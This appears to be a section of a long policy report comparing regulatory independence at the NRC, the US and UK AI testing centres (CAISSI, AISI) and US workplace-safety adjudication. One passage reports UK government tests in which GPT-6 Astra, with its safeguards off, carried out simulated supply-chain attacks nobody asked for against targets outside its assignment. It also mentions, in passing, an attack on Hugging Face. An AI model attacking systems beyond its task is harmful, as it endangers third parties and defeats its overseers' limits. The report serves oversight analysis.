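From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission had a conflict of interest because the law required it both to help companies build nuclear power stations and to decide whether they were safe. Its safety staff had their own director but answered to the same commissioners as the staff promoting reactors.

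Doubts about this arrangement grew in the early 1970s, especially during long hearings on emergency cooling systems, which keep reactor fuel from melting if a pipe breaks. Specialists from the government's own laboratories testified that the evidence behind the cooling rules was weaker than the commission had suggested. Critics accused the commission of playing down such doubts to protect a growing industry.

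Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. It moved research and promotion to a new energy agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, and gave safety regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An official who thought a reactor was unsafe no longer had to persuade a superior who was also responsible for getting reactors built.

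However, much of the staff and some of their habits stayed the same. In March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that the old promotional philosophy still influenced how the NRC regulated. It also found that the NRC, as then organised, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety.

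### How Congress insulated the NRC

Five commissioners run the NRC. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms that end in different years. No more than three may belong to the same party, and the law lets the president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A new president who waits for terms to expire therefore needs about two and a half years to appoint a majority, but can choose the chair from among the sitting commissioners immediately.

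The nuclear industry pays for most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) work. Under a 1990 law and its successors, reactor owners pay annual fees and applicants pay by the hour for design reviews. The fees are compulsory, as in bank supervision. But Congress still decides each year how much the NRC may spend, so this funding makes the NRC more independent of individual companies than of politicians.

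None of this kept commercial considerations out of safety decisions entirely. In late 2001, NRC staff suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and considered ordering it to shut down for inspection by the end of the year, but they let it run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the decision. The staff gave that cost too much weight even though nobody had threatened a commissioner or withheld a fee.

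### What has weakened the NRC's insulation since 2025

In February 2025, President Trump ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to send their significant rules to the White House for review before publication. The order also bound them to the president's and attorney general's interpretation of the law.

A second order, on 23 May 2025, dealt only with the NRC. It gave the agency at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and required it to rewrite its regulations by November 2026. The NRC also had to reconsider its standards for radiation exposure, consult the administration's cost-cutting team about reorganising its staff, and create a faster route for designs that the Energy or Defense Department had already tested. On that route, the NRC is not supposed to revisit risks those departments have addressed. The Energy Department also promotes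 nuclear power, so this partly reunites promotion with safety regulation, which Congress separated in 1974. The order's preamble criticises the NRC for not "efficiently promoting" nuclear energy.

The order also adds financial pressure to meet the deadline by calling for a cap on the hourly fees the NRC can collect for each review. Suppose the cap allows for 30,000 hours, and with 2,000 hours left the staff find a possible flaw in the cooling system that would take 8,000 hours to resolve. The NRC could collect no fees for 6,000 of those hours. It could still do the work, or reject the application, but approving it with conditions would be easiest.

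On 13 June 2025, three weeks after the second order, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chair whose term ran until 2029. The White House gave no cause of the kind the statute requires, and the administration disputes that Congress can limit such dismissals. A spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders pursue the same goals. Staggered terms and party balance were meant to prevent that kind of uniformity among commissioners.

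Since the dismissal, any commissioner who thinks a reactor needs another six months of analysis has to consider that saying so could end his or her term. Outsiders can't measure how often this changes a vote, because a commissioner who gives in can usually offer a respectable technical argument for doing so.

### Was the NRC too cautious?

The order's defenders have a serious complaint about nuclear licensing. By the order's count, the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed. Only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million preparing its first design for certification. It applied at the end of 2016, and the certification took effect in early 2023.

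The regulator's incentives also favor delay. People blame a regulator for an accident at a plant it approved, but rarely for deaths from the smoke of a coal-fired station that ran because the plant was never built. Suppose a two-year delay prevents 2 expected deaths from an accident, while pollution from the coal station kills 20 people. The delay causes a net 18 deaths, yet no investigation will trace those 20 deaths to the regulator. Insulating the regulator from politics can make this worse, because it weakens the pressure that might otherwise lead the regulator to count them.

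But the NRC can't have caused the whole decline. Utilities began cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, when the agency was new, as electricity demand slowed and interest rates rose. New safety requirements did add to costs after Three Mile Island, often by forcing changes to half-built plants. The NRC licensed 14 new reactors between 2012 and 2018, but companies have finished only two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Vogtle took about four years to license and more than ten to build, and its cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion, largely because the builders started with an incomplete design, had to redo poor work, and lost their main contractor to bankruptcy. NuScale's first American project collapsed in 2023, after certification, because the power had become too expensive.

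Regulatory caution probably explains part of the cost of American reactors, but much less of why so few have been built. The figure of two completed reactors also leaves out designs that companies never submitted because they expected a slow review, so the licences granted make the licensing process look somewhat better than it is.

Congress had also begun to speed up the NRC without touching its independence. The ADVANCE Act, passed with large majorities from both parties in 2024, required the NRC to make efficiency part of its mission and reduced the hourly fee for developers of advanced reactors. In December 2025 the NRC finished its safety review of a Wyoming reactor designed by the company TerraPower in about 18 months, instead of the 27 it had originally planned. Supporters of the executive order can fairly claim some credit, since the NRC shortened the schedule after the order was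 issued. It is harder to see how dismissing Hanson contributed. A deadline, more staff and a duty to explain each delay would push a slow regulator to work faster without dictating its decisions.

### What carries over to AI models

The Boeing 737 MAX case shows that the people closest to a product can spot its dangers and still fail to warn anyone who could act. An AI developer's engineers would be in the same position if a regulator asked them to make safety findings on its behalf. They would need a duty to report serious doubts as well as broken rules, and a way to report them without going through their managers. OpenAI's limits on whom Apollo Research may talk to already resemble the buffer between Boeing's engineers and the regulator.

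MCAS also shows the risk of changing a system after its review has started. Boeing strengthened the software in 2016 without making sure that the FAA's specialists knew. An AI model that passes review in March may likewise be a rather different system by June. A rule could require the developer to report any change that would have altered the reviewer's tests, and let the reviewer, rather than the developer, decide whether the changed model counts as new.

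The 1974 split has an obvious application too. The American government's AI testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business.

The comparison is weaker on standards. A failure that would destroy an airliner must be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would suffer a particular failure of this kind about once in 67 years. The NRC similarly aims for less than one case of serious core damage in 10,000 years of reactor operation, or roughly one a century across the 94 US reactors. There is no agreed limit on how often an AI agent may break into another company's network, and no reliable way to check whether an agent meets one. An aircraft engineer with delegated powers mostly decides whether a design meets a standard that somebody else wrote. An AI engineer in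 that role would often have to decide what the standard should be, which is a much bigger decision to leave to a company's employee.

(The numbers are only as good as their assumptions, of course. MCAS looked acceptable on paper because Boeing assumed that pilots would react quickly.)

AI models also change much faster than aircraft or reactors. Boeing announced the MAX in 2011 and won certification in 2017. The executive order limits reactor licensing decisions to 18 months, but an AI model that waited that long would probably no longer be frontier when it launched. A three-month delay uses up less than 1% of a reactor's initial 40-year licence, but a quarter of a model's first year. The objection about over-caution is therefore stronger for AI, at least for reviews that start when the model is finished. Reviewing a developer's monitoring and security every few months, and testing models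 while they train, would take up much less of that year.

Aviation also has many experts whom no manufacturer employs, including airline pilots, accident investigators and foreign regulators. After the second MAX crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. Nuclear power has the Navy and the national laboratories, whose scientists raised some of the doubts that led to the Atomic Energy Commission's abolition. But few people outside AI companies have trained a frontier model or watched one being trained, so a government reviewer will have to hire many of its specialists from the developers. Such hiring can go badly, as it did with Collin Burns, who was director of the American testing centre for four days. The usual remedy is to keep recruits off cases involving their former employer, which works well in an industry with hundreds of firms. With perhaps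 five leading AI developers, each recruit would miss about a fifth of the cases, the ones he or she understood best.

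## Government testing centres: the United States and the United Kingdom

The American and British governments each employ specialists who test frontier models, often before release. Neither country's testing centre can stop a release or has a legal right to demand a model. The American centre stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026, while the British one published a result that September in which OpenAI's new flagship looked considerably worse than an earlier model.

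### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration set up the American centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match Trump's preferred term for AI.

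Despite the name changes, staff still test whether models could help people hack computers or make biological and chemical weapons. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI first agreed to provide models, and in 2026 they renegotiated their terms to fit the administration's AI plan. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. *Google, Microsoft, xAI to give US early access to AI models* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) reports that developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

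By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Few of the results are public. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

Congress gave the centre $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its total funding for the year at about $15 million, because the centre can also spend half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. A bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, which the House science committee approved unanimously in June, would give the centre a permanent basis in law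 and $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks it will eventually need about $100 million, but House rules kept the committee from authorising more than $20 million.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the committee in July that the centre needs more money to recruit experts for "tours of duty" from much better-paid private jobs. Such temporary posts may be the only realistic way to get them. But a specialist who joins for two years will probably then seek a job at one of the companies whose models they tested.

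The centre has also had three heads in 2026. The White House forced out Collin Burns in April after four days. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job, which removed his most obvious financial conflict. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A department official said everyone had understood from the start that Fall was an interim choice (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, then became acting director as well and still held both jobs in November. An acting head who also has another agency to run has less time to defend a finding that the White House dislikes.

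### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that gives security agencies the main say over models with dangerous hacking abilities. The full text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The order directs several agencies to build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and to set a threshold on it. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on reaches the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects military networks, decides after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

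The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run power grids or banks, and can work with the government to choose those partners. This early access is meant to let defenders find and repair weaknesses in their systems before attackers get a model that can exploit them. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, says that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14 days. Only the final version included the Commerce Department in the list of departments to consult.

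All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 July. The government could start testing the model on 1 June, find on 28 June that it can break into payment systems, and ask for another month. The developer could refuse and give the banks the model on 1 July as planned.

The order also leaves out much of what a safety review should cover. A model that could help somebody make a dangerous virus wouldn't qualify if it was bad at hacking. Access depends on a planned release, so reviewers might never see a prototype that a company means to keep for itself, like the one mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. The Congressional Research Service adds that major developers could decline to take part, and that 30 days could be too short to find the risks.

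The administration finished the details by its August deadline but did not publish them. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, so the companies under review know more about the rules than the public does. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

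### Who checks the NSA director?

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside this process has the expertise and the access to catch a mistake.

Suppose the benchmark has 100 hacking tasks, and a model must complete 60 to qualify. A new model completes 58. The director could keep the threshold at 60, or decide that the tasks were harder than intended and lower it to 55. Either choice might be correct. But the director alone makes these decisions and the figures are secret, so no outsider can tell whether the threshold changed because it was wrong or because of who built the model.

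The arrangement is reasonable in some respects. The NSA knows more about breaking into computers than almost anyone, and publishing the tasks would help attackers and let developers train their models to do well or badly on them. A mistaken designation also delays a participating developer by at most 30 days, but this limit is less reassuring because officials can use the designation in other decisions. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute worries that the government's part in choosing trusted partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration.

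Liu proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term technical work under government contracts. They already have secure buildings and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government officials would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud computing services for federal use. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

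This would be a clear improvement. If an assessor reported that a model had completed 58 tasks, an official who wanted to designate it anyway would have to explain why to people who understood the subject. But the assessors would be much less independent of the government. Liu wants the Defense Department to designate them and points out that they already work under its contracts. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a research centre that repeatedly contradicted the NSA director would be contradicting a senior official of its main customer. It would be safer if another department paid for these assessments, or if the assessors sent a classified copy of each one to the congressional intelligence committees.

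Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* compares the order with drug approvals and vehicle safety. In those fields, the government publishes its criteria or keeps records that courts, journalists and independent experts can eventually examine. The government could keep its AI test questions secret and still publish how many models it had assessed, how many had qualified, and how often the director had changed the threshold.

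### The end of the American reports

A few days after Trump signed the order, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. This account comes from unnamed sources in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. The same sources said White House officials had also told the centre to take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

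Some secrecy is justified, but the centre had published assessments before June, and the reason for the halt was temporary. The administration met the order's August deadline for the testing framework, yet ABC News reported in November that the centre was still not publishing. If the original explanation was true, someone now has a different reason for keeping the reports private.

Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and there is little sign of an answer so far. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Lutnick on 16 October that his department had produced no documents for her oversight requests and had not formally replied to any of them in nearly two years, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). Her complaint concerns the whole department, so it is weak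 evidence about CAISSI, but it suggests that the department sees little risk in ignoring a member of the minority party, who cannot issue a subpoena on her own.

OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has lobbied to preserve and strengthen it. This support is a reason for slight concern, because it could mean the centre is too lenient. A more innocent explanation is that OpenAI prefers civilian specialists it has worked with for two years to intelligence officials who might delay a launch for reasons they can't share. Both explanations could be partly true.

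### Tests that don't settle the decision

CAISI can't block a model, but the Commerce Department, which it belongs to, can. Early in the summer of 2026, the department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* says this forced Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, even those living in the United States. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration.

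CAISI had apparently tested Anthropic's model a few days before it went offline, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on what it could do. According to Transformer, the tests had little effect on the government's decision, which emerged from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Outsiders can't be sure how much the tests counted in private. The decision was one of the government's strongest actions against an AI model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the department to restore access.

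That should bother people who want strict controls, because a dangerous test result may not lead to any, and also people who want few controls, because a good result may not keep a model on sale. Five Democratic senators raised the second problem on 3 August, calling the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and warning that customers might turn to Chinese models. They asked for a statutory framework.

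Obernolte's bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, but that wouldn't by itself make officials listen to it. The bill also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department, because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth. The alternatives also have conflicts of interest, since the Energy Department has supercomputing agreements with AI companies and the Defense Department wants the most capable models for itself.

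### Moving CAISSI's staff closer to the White House

*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 12 October 2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. The source for the plan, an unnamed White House official, blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. An unnamed Commerce official said that Lutnick had six months earlier invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

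In November two former government officials, also unnamed, told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre, according to ABC News. Their account and the earlier one support each other, since they seem to come from different people, but they differ on how formal the change is. It is reasonably likely that the White House now supervises some of the centre's work directly, but much less clear who can order whom to do what.

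Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. They have particular reason to worry about Cairncross. Sources say he helped stop the public reports. He also advises the NSA director on which models qualify under the order, and he helps run the Super Intelligence Force's work on the Accord. If he supervises the testers too, he could influence what they test, what happens to the results, and whether anyone else reads them.

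Others think the change could give CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because the centre's work had little influence when officials restricted Anthropic's models. A tester with direct access to Cairncross has a better chance of affecting the next decision than one who reports through NIST. Kratsios has also told Congress that the centre needs more resources.

In the three-link model from the first section, the hypothetical government laboratory with good access scored 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.315. Suppose that working closer to the White House raised the last figure, the chance that someone acts on a report, to 0.7. The score would rise only if the middle figure, the chance of full reporting, stayed above (0.9 × 0.5)/0.7, or about 0.64. If it fell to 0.6, the score would be 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.294, slightly lower than before.

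Giving a candid tester more influence would be useful, but the benefit could be lost if the tester learned that some findings were unwelcome and began to describe them more gently, even if no one gave an improper order. The administration could answer much of the criticism by letting CAISSI publish again. Readers could then compare its new reports with those from before June and with British reports on the same models.

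### AISI's place in the British government

The UK AI Security Institute began as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park where leading developers agreed that governments could test their models before release. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff are civil servants who work for a minister. No act of Parliament created it or gives it powers, and it says it isn't a regulator.

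AISI's advantage over CAISSI is mainly size. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, while ABC News puts its budget at about eight times CAISSI's. The two funding comparisons are consistent because Transformer includes the loan in CAISSI's funding, for a total of $15 million, while ABC News counts only the $10 million from Congress. They imply AISI budgets of roughly $90 million and $80 million, respectively.

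| | CAISSI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent department | Commerce, through NIST | Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Founding statute | None | None |
| Yearly funding | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million |
| How it gets models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Power to block a release | None | None |
| Published assessments | Stopped in June 2026 | Continued |

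AISI also seems to have more influence within its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, became its interim director. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on defending their networks. AISI therefore already has the closeness to power that worries people about CAISI, but this has not stopped it from publishing. That suggests the American problem has less to do with where the testers sit than with what the officials above them want.

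British ministers can redirect the institute too. In February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day his department announced an agreement with Anthropic about using the company's AI in public services. The department promotes the AI industry, buys its products or encourages others to, and employs the people who test them. It therefore has much the same conflict of interest as the Commerce Department.

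### What AISI published in 2026

AISI used to be more cautious about naming companies. When it published early test results in May 2024, it reported that all five models were highly vulnerable to simple tricks for getting round their safeguards. It identified the models only by colours, such as Red and Purple, so customers could not find out which one was the worst.

On 28 September 2026, AISI published test results for a named model, GPT-6 Astra, while OpenAI was selling it. AISI had tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches a target by tampering with software the target relies on. Nobody had asked Astra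 for the attacks, and their targets were outside the assignment.

The attacks took place entirely in a simulation, and customers don't get the model with its filters off. Even so, the finding was awkward for OpenAI, which had begun releasing Astra on 3 September and was still dealing with the consequences of the attack on Hugging Face. A reviewer that mainly wanted to please OpenAI could easily have softened the wording or left out the comparison with the older model.

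AISI's timing was less impressive, because it tested the model before release but published its results 25 days after the release began. OpenAI may have had the results in time to improve its safeguards, but a hospital or bank deciding in early September whether to give Astra access to its network did not have them.

Transformer points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, and none that CAISI found. This suggests that AISI is technically skilled, but it is weaker evidence of independence, because the developers wrote the reports and chose what to include. CAISI may also have reported findings privately to security officials or to the companies.

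### Who could have stopped the Astra report?

The minister probably could have delayed the report, because AISI is part of a government department and no statute requires it to publish or stops a minister from telling it to wait. Civil service rules don't protect the report, though they do protect AISI's staff better than anything protected Collin Burns, because British civil servants generally get their jobs through open competition and ministers can't simply dismiss them.

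Security officials could have objected that the details would help attackers. OpenAI could also have objected, by asking AISI to remove confidential material or by hinting that it might share less next time. Politico reported in 2024 that several developers had been slow to give AISI models before release, despite their promises at Bletchley Park. The institute had no way to compel them, and it still has none.

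None of these people stopped the Astra report, and that counts in AISI's favour. But it wasn't a very hard test for the British government, because OpenAI is an American company and a critical report about it did little harm to any British minister. A finding that a model already in use across British public services was leaking personal data would be a harder test. So would a bad result for a developer about to announce a large data centre in Britain.

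Published reports also don't show how many others stayed private. If AISI tested 20 models and published only the 5 reports that caused ministers the least trouble, it could still look independent. It could address this doubt by publishing a list of every model it tests, with the date and, where there is no report, a general reason why. CAISI could do the same for its 40 or more evaluations.

Britain already has a stronger arrangement in the Office for Budget Responsibility, which checks the government's economic plans. The Treasury funds the office, but a separate statute requires it to publish forecasts at least twice a year and gives it full discretion over how it works. A parliamentary committee must agree to the appointment or dismissal of its chair. The office regularly embarrasses the ministers who fund it. Parliament could give AISI a similar duty to publish without giving it any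 power over developers, though AISI would still need their permission to see the models.

### The call for an AI bill and a single regulator

On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single AI regulator, arguing that AI poses severe risks to human rights. The government does not have to accept the proposal. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but more than two years after the election it had not introduced a bill to create them.

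Britain relies mostly on existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data and Ofcom for online safety, each of which applies its own law to AI. This works tolerably well when AI causes a familiar kind of harm. If a lender's software discriminates against some applicants, existing laws forbid it and regulators can enforce them. The approach works badly for a model that attacks computers outside its assignment during a test, because no regulator clearly has the job of deciding whether its developer should be allowed to release it.

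A single regulator could fill this gap, but Parliament would have to decide what to do with AISI. Putting it inside the new regulator would give its testers legal backing. But the same body would then test models and judge and penalise their developers, who might be less willing to show AISI problems they had found themselves. Keeping AISI separate would preserve some of that openness and let the regulator question AISI's results before acting on them. If a developer refused to hand over a model, the regulator could use its own powers to obtain it.

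Keeping the regulator separate from AISI is more expensive because specialists are scarce. The regulator would need perhaps a few dozen technical staff of its own, hired from the same small group of people that AISI, CAISI and the developers already compete for. Without anyone who could judge a test result, it would have to accept whatever AISI told it and would not be independent in practice.

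## Separating investigation from judgment: workplace safety and US law

American agencies have both investigated and judged cases since the nineteenth century, as a single British AI regulator might. Congress and the courts have tried several ways to separate the people who build a case from the people who decide it.

### Why investigators can judge badly

Someone who has built a case can misjudge it without being dishonest. Suppose an official starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a developer broke a safety rule. She then reads test logs that are four times as likely to exist if the developer broke the rule as if it didn't, which raises her estimate to 50%. Months later she judges the case, and the agency's lawyers present the same logs, which look as damning as they did before. If she treats them as fresh evidence, her estimate rises to 80%, although she has learned nothing new.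 A judge who also started at 20% but first saw the logs at the hearing would end at 50%.

Investigators also hear things that never come up at a hearing, such as a tip from a former employee that nobody could confirm, and a company can't rebut what it doesn't know about. Pride also makes an agency reluctant to clear a model it has publicly called dangerous, because that would mean admitting a mistake.

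The FTC is the usual example. Its commissioners vote to bring a case, an in-house judge hears it, and the commissioners then decide the appeal. Joshua Wright, then a commissioner, pointed out in 2015 that for almost twenty years the commission had sided with its own staff in every such appeal, whichever way the in-house judge had ruled. Bringing only strong cases could explain a high success rate, but it less easily explains a perfect one, because the in-house judges had heard the same evidence and sometimes ruled against the staff.

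The case for keeping investigation and judgment in one agency is that separating them spreads expertise thin, slows cases and makes policy less coherent. A second body needs its own specialists, and AI specialists are scarce. It also adds a stage at which a case can be delayed. If one body writes a rule and another decides what it means, companies may get two different answers to the same question. A single agency can at least give one answer, and it can change its policy after a case shows that the policy was wrong.

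American law has settled on three compromises. One agency can both investigate and judge if it keeps the staff who do each separate, two agencies can divide the work, or an agency can investigate and then ask a court to decide.

### One agency with an internal wall

In 1946, Congress separated investigation from judgment within federal agencies through section 554(d) of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how those agencies work. The section applies when a statute requires an agency to decide a case on the record after a hearing. An administrative law judge, who is an agency employee, runs the hearing and usually writes the first decision. The judge may not report to anyone who investigates or prosecutes for the agency, or discuss disputed facts privately with either side. Staff who investigated or prosecuted a case may not help decide that case or a factually related one,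 except as witnesses or as lawyers in the open proceedings.

But this separation doesn't apply to the heads of an agency. Section 554(d) exempts "the agency or a member or members of the body comprising the agency", which is why FTC commissioners can approve a complaint and later rule on it. The exemption exists because agency heads are responsible for policy, and they can't carry it out if they have no say in which cases to bring or how to resolve them.

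Another exemption covers initial licences. If Congress required developers to get a licence before releasing a frontier model, this exemption would let the staff who had tested the model advise privately on whether to grant the licence, unless Congress wrote a stricter rule into the new law.

Companies have argued that the Constitution requires more than this, mostly without success. The leading case is *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). Wisconsin's medical board investigated a doctor, Duane Larkin, and then scheduled a hearing at which the same board would decide whether to suspend his licence. He objected that the board could not judge its own investigation fairly. The Supreme Court unanimously held that combining the two functions does not by itself violate due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. It compared the board to a judge who signs an arrest warrant and later presides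 at the trial.

The Court allowed for exceptions. Adjudicators are presumed honest, but a party can overcome that presumption by showing that, given ordinary human weakness, the risk of bias in the particular case is too high. In 2016 the Court found such a risk where Pennsylvania's chief justice had helped decide a condemned prisoner's appeal after approving, as district attorney, the decision to seek the death penalty against him. A developer would therefore need evidence about a particular official, and an objection only to the agency's structure would be unlikely to succeed.

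### When a court has to decide

Until 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could bring a fraud case before its in-house judges or in federal court. The Wall Street Journal found in 2015 that over about five years the SEC had won against 90% of defendants before its in-house judges and 69% in court. The gap may partly reflect which cases the SEC chose to bring before those judges.

The SEC fined George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, $300,000 for fraud in an in-house case, and he argued that he should have had a jury. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court agreed, 6–3. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in civil cases of the kind that courts of law traditionally heard. The majority reasoned that securities fraud closely resembles the common-law claim of fraud, and that a fine meant to punish or deter is a remedy only courts of law could impose. An agency seeking such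 a fine for securities fraud must now go to court.

It is uncertain how far *Jarkesy* reaches. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Court let a government body fine employers over workplace hazards without a jury because Congress had created safety duties unknown to the common law. *Jarkesy* distinguished that decision without overruling it. A duty to keep an AI agent inside its test environment looks more like a workplace rule than like fraud, though a developer's lawyer would probably compare it to negligence, which, like fraud, is an old common-law claim. An order to hold back a model differs from a fine because courts traditionally issued such orders without a jury. An AI regulator could therefore have the power, on its own authority, to halt a model but not to fine its developer.

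### One contested citation, from inspection to court

Congress split responsibility for workplace safety between two bodies in 1970. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, writes safety rules, inspects workplaces and issues citations. The three-member Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC) decides cases in which employers contest those citations. OSHRC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Budget and Justification* (2026) describes the commission as "completely independent" of OSHA and the Labor Department.

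Suppose an OSHA inspector finds a metal press without a guard. OSHA has six months from the violation to issue a citation. In this case, it proposes a $12,000 penalty and gives the employer two weeks to fit a guard. The employer has 15 working days to contest the citation, the penalty or the deadline for fitting the guard. If it does nothing, the citation becomes final and no court can review it. Workers can contest only the time allowed for fixing the hazard.

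If the employer contests, the Labor Department sends the papers to the Review Commission, and the case goes to one of the commission's administrative law judges. The department's lawyers must then prove the violation to a judge who doesn't work for the department. A case this small might go through simplified proceedings, which drop most of the formal rules and cover penalties up to $20,000. If the proposed penalties are $205,000 or more, a settlement judge first tries to get the two sides to agree.

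OSHA inspections rarely lead to a hearing. OSHA carried out 30,283 inspections in fiscal 2025, and the Review Commission received 1,615 new cases, about one for every 19 inspections. Its judges closed 1,753 cases that year, only 23 of them after a hearing. Settlements still depend on the judges, because each side bargains based on how it expects a neutral judge to rule.

The judge's decision becomes final after 30 days unless one of the three commissioners orders a review. If one does, the full Commission decides the case. The losing side can then appeal to a federal court of appeals, which accepts the Commission's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

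Having a separate tribunal judge cases adds little to the cost of enforcement. The Commission requested $14.2 million for fiscal 2027, roughly 2% of OSHA's recent budget of around $630 million. The Commission's judges and commissioners have separate staffs so that neither group influences the other. An AI tribunal would cost more per case because it would hear fewer cases and need experts who are harder to find.

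The serious drawback is delay. An employer that contests a citation in good faith does not have to install the guard until the Commission's order is final. Investigate Midwest's *Federal worker safety commission has zero members as backlog grows* (2025) likewise reports that employers can leave the hazard uncorrected and the fine unpaid while a case is under review.

If a hazard could kill or seriously injure someone before OSHA's ordinary process ends, the Labor Department can ask a federal judge to order the work to stop. The process is faster in mines, where a federal inspector who sees an imminent danger can order miners out immediately, without going to court first. The operator can then challenge the order before a separate mine safety commission. Congress in effect accepted that some mines would be closed for a few days by mistake, because leaving a dangerous mine open would be worse.

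### Whose reading of a rule prevails

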